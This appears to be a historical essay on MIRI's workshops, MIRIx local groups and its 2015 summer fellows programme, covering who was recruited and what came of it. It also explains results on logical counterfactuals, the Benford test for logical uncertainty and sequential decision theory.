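Readers commenting on *Some MIRI Workshop Stuff*, a participant's notes on the workshop, discussed whether a 1982 paper by Gaifman and Snir already contained the theorem. One thought it probably did not, but had not understood enough of the paper to be confident. A senior logician might have been able to answer the question immediately.

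### Guests who stayed in their own fields

John Baez, a mathematics professor at UC Riverside, was among the few senior guests. He attended the December 2013 workshop, where a main theme was how a machine should treat conjectures it can neither prove nor disprove. According to *Results from MIRI's December workshop*, a reasoner that learns of a pair of twin primes larger than any it has seen should become very slightly more confident in the twin prime conjecture. In the group's harder test, if the evidence indicates that a property holds for exactly 90% of the numbers from 1 to 10¹⁰⁰, a reasoner should be about 90% confident that it holds for an arbitrary number in that range. The best earlier proposal, by Abram Demski, failed this test.

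Results from earlier workshops had been slow to appear even as drafts, so this time the participants wrote seven short reports during the week and the days after. Baez wrote about the workshop on his blog, and MIRI's report recommended his post as an introduction to the workshop's two main themes. Baez had been explaining mathematics and physics online since 1993, so his post was useful publicity whether or not he worked on the problems.

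John Baez was in some ways a very promising recruit. In *John Baez on Research Tactics*, Muehlhauser introduced him as someone who had left higher category theory and quantum gravity for more practical work because he was worried about climate change. He also already believed in March 2012, with some reservation, that AI safety would be important in the future, according to GiveWell's *Notes from conversation with John Baez*.

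But Baez had already changed fields once, for a different cause, and his research was now on networks and information theory. He told Muehlhauser that he works on a problem only when he thinks it is important and can see how to solve it. Until then he keeps it on a list, sometimes for years. A week in Berkeley might have persuaded him that MIRI's problems were important, but it was unlikely to show him how to solve them, since they often still lacked a definition. His public concerns about AI have also differed from MIRI's. In *Interview with Micah Zarin*, Baez (2026) regretted not having mentioned AI's energy use, the layoffs companies hope to make with it and the money it brings to oligarchs.

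Ramana Kumar, a computational logician at Cambridge, attended the Oxford workshop and later contributed without leaving his field. He and Fallenstein used HOL, a program for writing and checking formal proofs, to specify an endless chain of reasoning systems in which each system trusts the next, provided that no system can pass a task along forever. MIRI considered this a partial solution to the Löbian obstacle. In *July 2015 Newsletter*, Bensinger (2015) announced that the two had received $36,750 for further work from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that funds research on AI risk. Kumar's contribution is much closer to what MIRI had hoped clearly stated problems would produce, since he already had tools that applied to the obstacle.

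### The introductory workshops of 2015

After publishing the agenda, MIRI could teach the problems topic by topic. Three of the 2015 workshops were on decision theory, two were on logical uncertainty and one was on Vingean reflection. All six were in Berkeley, the first from Monday to Wednesday and the others over weekends. Fallenstein, LaVictoire, Soares and Yudkowsky attended every one, so there were fewer than two guests for each MIRI researcher.

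MIRI held no introductory workshop on corrigibility, value learning or realistic world-models, although each had its own supporting paper. It chose topics that were among those with the most mathematics to show a visitor.

The first workshop had five outside participants and the others had seven each, for a total of 40. All were different people, whereas MIRI had kept inviting the same guests back to its seven earlier workshops. Only five of the 40 had been to one of those seven: Jacob Hilton, Jan Leike, Abram Demski, Jonathan Lee and Michele Reilly.

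The other 35 were new to the workshops, but some of them already knew MIRI or the problems it worked on. Nick Hay had spent the summer of 2006 working on Friendly AI with Yudkowsky. Sam Eisenstat had been organising a local MIRIx group at the University of Waterloo. Three months before the first workshop, Eisenstat (2015) told the group's members in *Notes for the next MIRIxUW workshop* that he wanted to look at what conditions a good theory of logical counterfactuals should satisfy.

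Twenty-eight of the 40 came from universities or research institutes, eight from companies and one from the Israeli army, and three were independent. The universities ranged from Harvard and MIT to Goucher and Denison, two small American colleges, and the companies included Google and Ericsson. MIRI's rosters give affiliations but not fields or ranks, and its summaries mention only "different backgrounds". Readers cannot tell from them how many of the guests were mathematicians, or whether MIRI got the experienced researchers it had wanted since 2013. Affiliation is also a poor substitute for field. For example, Eisenstat, who refuted the conjecture described below, is listed as an employee of Twitter.

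Three days left little time for research once the guests had learned the problems. MIRI wanted them to begin projects they could continue afterwards, and its page links each of the six workshops to forum posts about such projects. Some guests also wrote papers. Four of the six people who wrote "Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test" had attended one of these workshops. But three of the four, Scott Garrabrant, Evan Lloyd and Siddharth Bhaskar, were already at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and might well have worked together anyway.

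That summer the Future of Life Institute awarded MIRI $250,000 over three years for work on the agenda. Bensinger wrote that the money would fund three workshops and several researcher-years. From 2016, some of MIRI's workshops were on machine learning.

### Garrabrant's conjecture on proof length

At the first introductory workshop, in early May 2015, Garrabrant proposed an answer to part of the agenda's problem about counterfactuals. A small program in Soares's guide illustrates the problem. Its agent returns "two" although "three" would have led to a high outcome. In ordinary logic, "if the agent returns three, the outcome is high" and "if the agent returns three, the outcome is low" are both true, but only because the agent does not return three and a false assumption implies everything.

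The two statements may still differ in how hard they are to prove. Someone can prove that three leads to a high outcome just by reading the relevant line of code. To prove that it leads to a low outcome, they must first work out that the agent returns two, which means that "the agent returns three" is false and anything follows from it.

Garrabrant conjectured that a difference in proof length separates real counterfactuals from spurious ones. Under his conjecture, if the shortest proof that φ implies ψ is much shorter than the shortest proof that φ implies the negation of ψ, then ψ is what would have happened if φ had been true.

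Garrabrant deliberately kept the conjecture informal. It did not specify a proof system or define "much shorter". It also relied on people's intuitions about what would really have happened, because a formal definition of that would already have solved many of the open problems. Most people at the workshop thought the conjecture had to be wrong. After failing to find a counterexample, they began to call it the "trolljecture".

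Eisenstat found a counterexample soon afterwards. It uses Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, and an agent with two possible actions. Action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not. Action 2 always yields 5. The agent looks for a proof in PA that action 1 would yield 10. It takes action 1 if there is one and action 2 otherwise.

PA is consistent, so action 1 would have paid 10. But the agent cannot find the proof it needs, so it takes action 2 and gets 5. PA can nevertheless prove that if the agent takes action 1, it gets 0. In slightly simplified form, the proof goes like this:

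1. Suppose the agent takes action 1. Its search must have succeeded, so PA proves that action 1 pays 10.
2. PA can also verify that the search succeeded, so it proves that the agent takes action 1 and gets 10.
3. The agent can get 10 only if PA is consistent. PA therefore proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, so PA must be inconsistent.
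5. If PA is inconsistent, action 1 pays 0.

PA cannot prove the opposite conclusion, that the agent would get something other than 0. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, so the agent's search would succeed, and the agent would take action 1 and get 0. PA cannot rule this out. If the conjecture were true, the agent would have got 0 by taking action 1 and, even more strangely, arithmetic would have been inconsistent if the agent had chosen differently.

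The conjecture depended on intuition, and *A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals* argues that the proof itself gives a reason to trust intuition here. This answers anyone who could have defended the conjecture by saying that intuition is unreliable in such an odd case. The proof starts from the agent's action and works backwards to the search that caused it, which Pearl's theory of causation forbids. For example, someone who imagines switching on a lawn sprinkler by hand should not conclude that its timer must have gone off. Pearl cuts the connection between an event and its causes before working out what would follow from the event, but nobody knew how to make the same cut in logic.

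LaVictoire revised the conjecture with two guests at the last workshop, Lee and Holger Dell of Saarland University. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* explains that they gave each statement a score between 0 and 1, which was close to 1 when the statement had a much shorter proof than its negation. They also added the facts people have in mind when they consider such a case, even if these contradicted the assumption. In Eisenstat's example, they assumed both that PA is consistent and that the agent takes action 1. A short proof using only the rules of the example then shows that the agent is paid 10. The shortest proof they knew of a different result had to use Gödel's theorem and was longer, so the right answer scored higher.

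LaVictoire was not very confident in the new version but hoped that a counterexample would at least be enlightening. Eisenstat refuted this version too. MIRI gave up on proof length as an account of counterfactuals, though its researchers kept thinking about it. A later post, *Counterfactual Induction*, combined the idea with a variant of logical induction.

Another guest at the May workshop tried a different test, later described in *Provability Counterfactuals vs Three* (2015). In 1998 David Galles and Judea Pearl had given three axioms for causal counterfactuals, and the guest suggested checking logical counterfactuals against them. The guest tested a version that counted y as a consequence of x whenever PA could prove that x implies y. It easily satisfied two of the axioms. The third, "reversibility", says that if x and w together lead to y, and x and y together lead to w, then x alone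 should lead to y.

The guest had told the workshop that reversibility failed, but more careful work afterwards found when it holds. If PA can prove both starting conditions, reversibility holds exactly when PA can also prove that x implies at least one of y and w. Without that proof, y and w might support each other while x leaves open whether both are true or both are false. The post applies this requirement to every case, which is too strong, because the axiom holds trivially when either starting condition has no proof.

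A reader commented that counterfactuals might be supposed to behave this way, since a causal loop can have more than one stable state. The guest thought this quite possible. The logic showed when the axiom held, but not whether a good theory of counterfactuals should satisfy it.

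## The local MIRIx groups

MIRI's own workshops each had room for about a dozen people. In May 2014 it invited mathematicians, computer scientists and formal philosophers around the world to organise their own workshops on Friendly AI and claim back their expenses (MIRI 2014). A workshop could be a few friends reading MIRI's papers, scribbling on whiteboards and going out to dinner, or several days of research on one problem. MIRI would sometimes send a research fellow to the first meeting, or arrange a video call, to give tutorials and answer questions.

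On its page for the programme, MIRI said it funded the programme because it wanted more people to think about AI safety problems and hoped to find researchers to invite to its main workshops and people to hire.

MIRI sponsored 36 MIRIx events in 2015, according to its review of that year. This figure doesn't show how many people took part, and a few busy groups could account for much of it, since a group that met every month would have held twelve events. The programme's page lists contacts for fifteen groups in ten countries, including groups in Fort Collins, Zagreb and Kagoshima. The list is undated and leaves out Eisenstat's group in Waterloo.

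### Los Angeles

The most productive group predated the programme. In 2013 Scott Garrabrant had an idea for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements by repeatedly finding sets of statements whose probabilities should add up to 1 but don't, and adjusting the probabilities. That December Garrabrant described it to Abram Demski, who had seemed to be just a smart person from the local Less Wrong meetup. Demski turned out to be almost the only other person working on the same problem, and had a better proposal. Garrabrant later called this "very lucky" in *History of the Development of Logical Induction*.

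The two held their first one-day workshop in April 2014, eight months before MIRI published the agenda. In the invitation, *Southern California FAI Workshop*, Garrabrant (2014) suggested five papers from MIRI's workshops as reading. Participants were expected to have some experience in mathematics but needed none in AI, and under-qualified people were welcome too. MIRI paid for the food. It asked the organisers not to use the name "mini-MIRI workshop", because it implied that MIRI was in charge, and suggested "MIRIx", by analogy with the independently run TEDx conferences.

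One reader of the invitation asked how the group would decide which ideas were safe to publish. Demski replied that MIRI's policy was to think hard about it and, as a first approximation, to publish only what helped Friendly AI and not AI in general. The reader doubted that this was enough, because someone with an exciting idea has a strong motive to believe that it reduces risk.

Garrabrant had not yet contacted MIRI, even to apply for a workshop. In August 2014 Garrabrant and Demski visited MIRI to discuss logical uncertainty with Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Christiano. They also talked about the probability that a very late digit of π is 0. Soon afterwards Garrabrant proposed a new project for the Los Angeles group, the "Benford test", which turns this kind of question into a precise requirement.

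The group failed for about six months. In March 2015, Garrabrant found an algorithm that met the requirement, thought it "really hacky and ugly", and asked MIRI for a summer job to turn it into a paper. MIRI hired Garrabrant as a contractor instead, and then as a full-time researcher that December.

Most of the paper's authors also attended MIRI's introductory workshops, but the algorithm predates the first one by two months, so the workshops deserve little credit for it. MIRI (2016) described co-author Evan Lloyd, who presented the paper at a conference in July 2016, as representing MIRIxLosAngeles.

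MIRI's attention probably mattered more to this group than its money. Food for a Saturday meeting is cheap, and the founders had found each other without help. But the conversation in Berkeley came just before the project the group became known for.

### What the Benford test asks of a reasoner

In many collections of numbers, the first digit is usually small, a pattern known as Benford's law. The digit d comes first with frequency log₁₀(1 + 1/d), which is about 30% for 1 and less than 5% for 9. The powers of 3 provably follow this law.

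In *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test*, Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues (2015) use a sequence of powers of 3 that grows extremely fast. The first number is 3³, or 27. The second is 3²⁷, or 7,625,597,484,987. The third is a tower of exponents containing that many threes, and people will probably never know its first digit. For each number, a reasoner must estimate the probability that the first digit is 1.

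The answer is no for the first two numbers, and each of the others has a definite yes-or-no answer. A reasoner that cannot compute it should assign yes a probability of log₁₀ 2, or about 0.301. Treating all nine possible digits as equally likely would wrongly give 1/9, so the reasoner must have learned something about powers of 3.

The test uses the whole sequence because almost any method looks good on a single question if it has enough time. Garrabrant explains in MIRI's *New paper* (2015) that a machine that searches through all possible proofs will eventually give every provable statement a probability of 1. The questions therefore get harder as the machine gets more time. A machine passes if its answers approach log₁₀ 2 as the sequence goes on.

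A program that prints 0.301 every time would also pass. To rule this out, Garrabrant and colleagues defined a general version of the test, which covers every sequence of statements that no fast program can distinguish from the flips of a biased coin. A sequence in which 30% of the statements are true doesn't always qualify. If half of the even-numbered statements were true and only a tenth of the odd-numbered ones, the overall figure would still be 30%, but a reasoner should notice the difference and answer 50% for the even-numbered statements and 10% for the odd-numbered ones.

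The definition therefore considers every program W that can quickly pick out some of the statements. Let r be the fraction of true statements among the first m that W picks, and k(W) the length of W in bits. The sequence counts as patternless, with probability p, if some constant c satisfies

|r − p| < c · k(W) · √(log log m) / √m

for every W and every m from 3 upwards. The permitted gap shrinks as m grows, at the rate that probability theory predicts for real coin flips. Longer programs get more leeway because there are so many of them that some will find an apparent pattern by luck.

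### How the algorithm passes

To answer question number N, the algorithm tries the candidate probabilities 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on up to 1. It checks each candidate P against pairs of short programs, X and Y, that both pick out question N. For each pair, it goes through the questions that both programs pick out until it reaches one that it has no time to settle. Suppose it settles Q questions, and the statement is true in a fraction F of them. The pair's score is the larger of two numbers:

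k(X) and |F − P| · √Q / (k(Y) · √(log log Q)).

A high score means either that X is long or that the candidate fits the record badly. For each Y, the algorithm finds the X with the lowest score. The highest of these scores over all Y is the candidate's worst case, and the algorithm outputs the candidate whose worst case is lowest.

To prove that this works, suppose question N belongs to a patternless sequence with probability p, and let Z be a program that picks out exactly that sequence.

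If the candidate is close to p, then X = Z keeps the score below a fixed limit whatever Y is, because no fast program can find a part of the sequence with a noticeably different frequency. If the candidate is far from p and Y = Z, every X picks out a part of the same sequence, where the frequency is again close to p, so the gap remains while Q grows and the score eventually passes any limit. Using longer programs for X does not keep the score down, because length raises it too. The algorithm's answers must therefore approach p.

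Nobody has proved that the first digits in the fast-growing sequence, the original example, are patternless, so the theorem shows that the algorithm passes the Benford test itself only on that assumption. The algorithm is also impractically slow, since it runs through all pairs of short programs for every candidate. For statements that are neither provable nor disprovable, its probabilities might never converge. Garrabrant and colleagues asked at the end whether any machine could pass the general test and also converge to logically consistent probabilities.

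The Los Angeles group kept looking for better methods. *The Bayes Score Meliorizer* describes one that excited people at one meeting "for a while" before it turned out to be little better than the existing algorithm.

Garrabrant saw the answer in February 2016, while walking to work at MIRI. His idea was to treat the probabilities as prices at which gamblers can bet. If the prices fail the Benford test, one type of gambler can turn a limited stake into unlimited winnings, and if they fail to settle on logically consistent values, another type can. A method whose prices neither type can exploit solves both problems, one of which came from the local group. Garrabrant and Jessica Taylor, another MIRI researcher, worked out the core of such a method that day. It became logical induction, MIRI's best-known result on logical uncertainty.

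### Canberra

The Canberra group also wrote *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015), which began at a MIRIx workshop. The paper considers how an agent should make a series of decisions when it is part of its environment, whereas Hutter's standard model treats the two as separate. MIRI had asked for this change in its agenda.

Philosophers have two main theories of how to make a single decision. Evidential decision theory treats an action as evidence about the world, while causal decision theory considers only what the action brings about. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take either a closed box alone or both that box and a second one containing a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it expected the agent to take that box alone. An evidential agent takes only the closed box and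 probably gets the million. A causal agent takes both, because its choice cannot change what is already in the closed box, and probably gets only the thousand.

The evidential agent does worse in another problem, where a parasite makes people fond of cats. It refuses to stroke a kitten because stroking is evidence of infection, even though stroking doesn't cause infection.

Everitt and colleagues found that evidential theory has two versions when an agent makes several decisions. Suppose the agent can first pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it. An agent that counts only its next action as evidence sees the doctor. An agent that counts its whole plan as evidence notices that it would never stroke a kitten, concludes that it is probably healthy and stays at home. Causal theory has only one version, because a causal agent never treats its own actions as evidence.

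Neither theory did better in every case, and neither could represent the logical link between an agent and its exact copy, so the agenda's main question about decision theory remained open. Still, people with their own expertise had published on a question close to MIRI's, as MIRI wanted such groups to do.

Tom Everitt, the group's listed contact, stayed with the subject. Everitt wrote a doctoral thesis on the safety of general AI under Hutter at the Australian National University, and by 2022 was leading a small DeepMind team that studied AI safety using causal models, according to the biography for a talk by Everitt (2022). The workshop may have helped, but as Hutter's student, Everitt was already close to the problems MIRI studied.

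### Seattle, Vancouver and Oxford

Groups without a researcher like Garrabrant or Hutter had a harder time. In Seattle, Quinn Maurmann hosted a weekend in the summer of 2014 and spent most of it on tutorials and exercises in logic, up to Löb's theorem. Late on Sunday the participants read half of the paper on probability and truth from MIRI's first workshop. Maurmann then tried and failed to prove a version of Löb's theorem for the paper's system, and wrote up the attempt in *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* (2014). The post started no discussion on Less Wrong, which Maurmann regretted.

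Maurmann described this in a mailing-list thread started by Evan Gaensbauer (2014), *MIRIxVancouver workshop*, which also shows how the Vancouver group struggled to get started. Several people were keen. One joked about "those papers I fake having read", and another said they would come "if I can understand the papers". Patrick LaVictoire advised the organisers to gather at least four people, begin with an afternoon or two, get projects started and finish with a silly ritual. Someone who had been to the Seattle weekend thought the exercises had been critical.

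Andrew McKnight, the other organiser, proposed a weekend in October, but one of the interested people was busy. The plan shrank to a single afternoon on corrigibility in late November, for about ten people. Those without the mathematics could come if they knew the related ideas especially well. Maurmann could not make the new date, which fell on the American Thanksgiving weekend. Arranging this took more than two months, and the difficulties were mostly with scheduling and prerequisites, which MIRI's offer to cover expenses did not solve.

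In Oxford, MIRIx instead referred to a workshop that the Future of Humanity Institute hosted with MIRI to develop the technical agenda for AI safety. Participants suggested research ideas and commented on topics already in the agenda. FHI names eight participants, including Paul Christiano, the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, and Katja Grace of MIRI. The workshop produced useful criticism, but it would have brought in few newcomers because the participants already worked on AI safety or related subjects.

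### The field guide and the end of the programme

By March 2019 MIRI had written a manual for the groups, the *Alignment Research Field Guide*. It compares AI alignment to a cube of solid iron a metre wide. Lifting the cube would take about 150 people, but only about ten can stand around it. Local groups were meant to give more people a way to work on the problem, so that MIRI would not become the bottleneck or the authority on what to think about.

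The guide recommends starting with one or two other people and adding a few more only once the work is going well. The members should elect a president at their first larger meeting, and should be willing to turn away people who don't fit. They should spend less than half of their meetings on existing material, and ideally less than a third. MIRI had seen people put off their own research indefinitely because there was always more to read. The guide therefore advises members to ask "What are *my* questions in this field?" rather than "What are the open questions in this field?"

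This was a sharp change from 2014, when MIRI published a list of the field's open questions and a reading guide to go with it. The new advice fits the Los Angeles group well, since Garrabrant and Demski each had a question before they met. It would have been less useful to the people in Vancouver who worried about understanding the papers.

When MIRI announced the guide, it said several groups were becoming more active. The Seattle group was restarting, the Vancouver group was looking for more people, and a new group was forming at the University of California, Irvine, under Daniel "Hermann". He is almost certainly the Daniel Herrmann of Irvine's philosophy of science department who later wrote *Cartesian Frames* (2021) with Garrabrant and Lopez-Wild, another Irvine philosopher. MIRI supported that research. It closed the MIRIx programme in 2024.

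## The 2015 summer fellows programme

The MIRI Summer Fellows Program, held in July 2015, lasted almost three weeks, while MIRI's other training consisted of three-day workshops or an afternoon with a local group. MIRI paid for the programme, and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which had taken over MIRI's courses in rational thinking, ran it. Nate Soares, by then MIRI's executive director, called it "a resounding success". One participant thought this was too strong, which led to an argument about how much credit a training programme deserves when some of its students are later hired.

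### Why the Center for Applied Rationality ran it

CFAR had grown out of MIRI. Its first short courses, in 2012, included a class or two on AI safety, but CFAR then dropped the subject from its official teaching. Its executive director, Anna Salamon, had worked at MIRI since 2008, according to Rice and Naik's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*.

By the end of 2014 CFAR had a workshop that people enjoyed, but it wanted to show that its teaching could affect the world. Its main goal for 2015 was to create a course that would make at least some people capable of working on an important problem that was short of talent. MIRI's problems fitted that description, and MIRI was looking for researchers.

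Salamon announced the programme on 28 April, ten weeks before it began. CFAR would go ahead only if it found at least 14 good participants. Readers of Less Wrong objected that most people had already planned their summers, and one suspected that the best candidates were the most likely to be busy.

The organisers admitted that the programme was a last-minute idea. They had considered waiting until 2016, but applications were better than they had feared. They also said they could not have planned it a year earlier, because AI risk had only since become a respectable subject. Many more mathematicians were now interested, and CFAR could run a course for MIRI without putting off its wider audience. If they were right, the public debate about AI risk helped MIRI recruit the fellows.

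### How it differed from a workshop

CFAR chose participants by interview, charged them nothing, and offered help with travel costs to people in exceptional need. It set no formal prerequisites but looked for mathematical ability and knowledge. It expected participants to have very different backgrounds, and planned to have them teach each other and to split them into groups where that made sense.

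The introductory workshops taught one topic from the agenda, while the summer programme also tried to improve how people reasoned. *AI Summer Fellows Program applications open*, CFAR and MIRI's later advertisement for a successor programme, lists two kinds of reasoning skill among that programme's aims. The first was what CFAR usually taught in its introductory and advanced workshops, including "double crux", in which two people who disagree look for a claim that would change both their minds. The second was forming accurate beliefs about the foundations of AI and other "philosophically tricky problems". This suited MIRI's agenda, since much of the work required defining concepts before proving anything about them.

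CFAR and MIRI ran a smaller version of the programme for 14 people in June 2016, and its timetable gives an idea of how the time was divided. MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* divides the 16 days into four phases. The participants spent four days on a CFAR retreat, two on a course about MIRI's research agenda and three working together on research topics, much as they would have at a MIRI workshop. In the last three days they practised forecasting, talked individually with MIRI's researchers and planned future projects. The remaining days were mostly days off.

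Only two of the 16 days were for teaching the agenda. MIRI also wanted its staff and possible collaborators to get to know each other, and its *Announcing a new colloquium series and fellows program* (2016) described the event as partly a "high-intensity research retreat". The programme was probably the closest MIRI came to carrying out Luke Muehlhauser's early plan to train its own recruits.

### How many people MIRI hired from it

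Soares first wrote about the programme's results when it was only a week old. In MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015), posted the day before a fundraiser, he wrote that the programme and the six summer workshops were meant to ease MIRI's "talent bottleneck". He said they were already helping, because two new researchers had signed on to start in late summer. The programme can hardly have been responsible for either hire. The two were probably Jessica Taylor and Andrew Critch, who started in August and September.

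MIRI's *September 2015 Newsletter* (2015) announced two more hires, Mihály Bárász and Scott Garrabrant, and credited them to MIRI's fundraiser and summer workshops. Malo Bourgon's *2015 in review* (2016) credited both job offers to the workshops and the fellows programme together. Neither was new to MIRI, since Bárász had been at its first workshop and Garrabrant was already a contractor.

Bárász had still not started by the summer of 2016. At that time, MIRI counted one full-time and two part-time researchers from the 2015 programme. By that count, Soares's earlier phrase "multiple MIRI hires" is accurate only if it includes the part-time researchers.

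### The dispute over its success

Soares assessed the programme in a statement for CFAR's annual review, which Pete Michaud of CFAR posted on Less Wrong that December as part of an appeal for donations. Soares said that many participants had gained skills relevant to alignment research, that the programme had led directly to the hires, and that CFAR had worked out how to develop such talent in practice.

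The participant who disagreed wasn't sure that anyone had gained new skills, and did not feel that they had. By their account, people had learned about new ideas, used skills they already had, become convinced of various positions, and made friends and contacts. The participant thought this was more than enough to explain the hires, and called the programme an interesting experiment that was hard to evaluate.

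Soares almost certainly wrote the reply, since the writer stood by "my claim". He said he had never meant that the programme developed skill in everyone, or even in the median participant. But he said it seemed to have had very large effects on a few people, and that at least one of the hires would not have happened without it. He had expected such a programme to nudge a few people slightly towards alignment research, so he considered it a resounding success if it led even one very talented person to take up the work within three weeks.

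A second defender wrote that the programme had produced two first-rate researchers for MIRI, "in my personal judgement as a mathematician, and excluding myself". Several others had been willing to join by the end, and the writer would have voted to hire them if MIRI had had more money and staff. The description fits Critch, a mathematician who had co-founded CFAR and was working at MIRI by then. If so, the two people who defended the programme most fully were the head of the organisation that paid for it and a founder of the organisation that ran it. They knew the hires better than outsiders could, but they had reasons to want the programme to look good.

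A reader who had agreed to help CFAR with its data found this definition of success odd, because CFAR could not use it to advertise. Another joked about telling a room of participants that only one of them would benefit much. The defenders replied that they wouldn't market a paid workshop that way, but this one had been free and experimental. They added that its value to MIRI was separate from its appeal to customers.

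They were right about that, because an employer with a few places to fill does not need the average applicant to improve. But the participant's objection was about skills, and Soares's answer was mostly about hires. The two accounts are compatible, since a programme can cause a hire by persuading someone to join MIRI and introducing them to their future colleagues, even if it doesn't improve their skills. Whether teaching or friendship was responsible mattered little to MIRI but a great deal to CFAR, which was asking donors for money on the grounds that it could teach people to think better.

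### What the best few results can prove

The programme brought together some people whom MIRI went on to hire, but the hires alone don't show that it changed what those people did. CFAR had selected applicants for mathematical ability, and anyone prepared to spend three weeks of their summer on AI alignment was already fairly interested in it. Some of the fellows might well have joined MIRI anyway.

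To separate the effects of selection and training, CFAR would have needed to know what happened to similar people who did not attend. Because the announcement came late, some people who wanted to come already had other plans, and they formed a rough comparison group. CFAR could have followed them for a year or two with little effort.

Even so, the numbers were probably too small to settle much. Suppose that the programme had only its minimum of 14 participants, that three of them went on to work for MIRI, and that none of 14 similar people who stayed away did so. The contrast looks impressive. But suppose instead that three of the 28 were going to join whatever happened. If 14 of the 28 were picked at random to attend, the chance that all three would be among them is

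(14 × 13 × 12) / (28 × 27 × 26) = 1/9.

A programme with no effect at all would therefore produce this result one time in nine.

With so few people, the best remaining evidence is their own accounts of what they would have done without the programme. CFAR (2017) collected such accounts in case studies. Garrabrant had a year of graduate school left that summer and was choosing between MIRI and a postdoc in combinatorics. After the programme he committed to MIRI and finished his doctorate in five months. He guessed that without the programme he would most likely have joined MIRI half a year later, but might have taken the postdoc.

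That is a smaller effect than a hire that would otherwise never have happened, so if Soares was thinking of Garrabrant, he probably overstated it. The effect was still valuable, because Garrabrant started in December 2015 and had the central idea of logical induction in February, well within the half-year he might have lost.

His explanation of the change also supports the sceptical participant's view. He said the programme had put him among people who made him excited about MIRI and encouraged him to graduate at an unusual time. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a logic student who became a MIRI research associate, had assumed he needed several more years of education before he could contribute, and learned at the programme that he did not have to wait for permission. But he also said CFAR had improved how he did research, and named double crux as one of the techniques that had helped. So the participant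 was probably right about how the programme changed people's plans, but too pessimistic in doubting that anyone had learned a skill.

These accounts are limited as evidence because CFAR chose to write about former participants who were doing work it considered valuable, and it relied on their own guesses about how their lives would have gone otherwise. Someone who attended, learned little and went back to their old plans would not have appeared.

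### Whether it was cheap

A commenter also argued in the programme's defence that anything that turned a few first-rate people into full-time safety researchers for under $100,000 was extremely effective. The commenter had heard from rich AI companies that were trying to set up safety teams but could not hire people with the right skills to work on safety full-time. MIRI could afford the sum, which was about 6% of the $1.58 million in contributions that Bourgon reports it received in 2015.

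The programme's effect on CFAR is less clear. CFAR had to write a lot of new material, train its own teachers and put aside most of the goals it had announced for the year. It also ran four of its main workshops in 2015, down from nine in 2014, and earned about $107,000 less from them after costs. A three-week programme can explain only part of that drop, but a budget for the programme alone would not have included any of it.

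The cost of a hire also has to be weighed against the value of the research. In 2016 Open Philanthropy granted CFAR $1,035,000 over two years, and cited the summer programme as one of the plausible successes of CFAR's teaching. It had doubts about CFAR's management and thought the organisation had improved only a little in two years, with the programme as a possible exception. When it decided on the grant, it guessed that helping MIRI recruit might be quite valuable. By the time it published *Center for Applied Rationality General Support*, it had evaluated MIRI and thought this help was worth substantially less, though it was still very unsure. It therefore accepted that the programme had found researchers for MIRI, but doubted how much they would achieve there.

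### The abandoned metric and the worry about recruiting

CFAR had meant to measure its results better than this. Its goals for 2015 included creating a measure of participants' strategic usefulness before and after its training, and starting to track it. It did both, then stopped tracking it because the measure was unwieldy and scoring people this way was too awkward to do regularly. Readers asked what the measure consisted of, and one guessed that CFAR was keeping it private so that nobody could game it.

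The first version of the December review said that CFAR had "solidly" met both goals and then moved on to something else. This alarmed one reader, who wrote that an organisation that had discovered it was making no progress would behave the same way, though dropping a bad measure is sensible. The review also described a deep kind of rationality that puts people in touch with what they already care about. This description and the summer programme made the reader worry that CFAR was changing from a charity for better thinking into a channel for sending people to MIRI, or even a "cult recruitment vehicle". The reader allowed that everything might be fine.

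CFAR apologised for the wording, which its staff had been discussing when the comment appeared, and rewrote the passage to say that the measure had been less useful than they had hoped. This addressed the complaint about candour but not the one about recruiting, and CFAR soon moved further in the direction the reader had feared. *Four free CFAR programs on applied rationality and AI safety* lists four free programmes for the summer of 2016, including one for machine learning researchers, with a day on the long-term effects of AI, and the second round of the MIRI fellowship. That December, Salamon wrote publicly about CFAR's new focus on AI safety.

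In 2018 CFAR and MIRI began a series of workshops called AI Risk for Computer Scientists, which mixed reasoning skills with discussion of AI risk. Rice and Naik count eight in the first year. A former CFAR staff member later recalled that most of CFAR's work between 2015 and 2018 was not recruiting for MIRI, although it ran a few programmes for that purpose and looked out for promising people at its ordinary workshops. After that, the new series became one of the two or three most important things CFAR did.

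The summer fellowship continued, and MIRI (2019) advertised the fifth one for August 2019. By late 2021, MIRI had ended the research programmes it had been hiring for, and CFAR no longer expected to recruit for MIRI in the same way.

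## Who joined MIRI, and who worked on AI safety elsewhere

Between March 2014 and July 2017, MIRI hired ten full-time research fellows. Seven of them had attended a MIRI workshop before the agenda was published in December 2014, and five of those seven had attended the three-week workshop in April 2013.

The table lists the ten roughly in the order they joined. MIRI's rosters give the date of each person's first workshop, and staff announcements such as MIRI's *Final fundraiser day* (2015) give most of the backgrounds. The last two rows are for Vanessa Kosoy, a paid research associate, and Mihály Bárász, who agreed to join in 2015 but put it off.

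| Name | Background | First recorded workshop | Joined | Route | Left, if known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benja Fallenstein | Mathematics degree, Vienna; then Bristol | April 2013 | March 2014 | Workshops | |
| Nate Soares | Software engineer, Google | December 2013 | April 2014 | Course list, then a workshop | Moved to management in 2015 |
| Patrick LaVictoire | Mathematics PhD, Berkeley; Quixey, a search company | April 2013 | March 2015 | Workshops | By July 2017 |
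| Jessica Taylor | Computer science master's, Stanford | April 2013 | August 2015 | Workshop, then spare-time research | By July 2017 |
| Andrew Critch | Mathematics PhD, Berkeley; trader at Jane Street | April 2013 | September 2015 | Workshops; co-founder of CFAR | At UC Berkeley by November 2017 |
| Scott Garrabrant | Mathematics PhD, UCLA | May 2015 | December 2015 | MIRIx, contract work, fellows programme | June 2024 |
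| Marcello Herreshoff | Mathematics degree, Stanford; Google | November 2012 | April 2017 | Early collaborator | |
| Sam Eisenstat | Pure mathematics, Waterloo; Google | May 2015 | April 2017 | MIRIx, workshops, forum results | |
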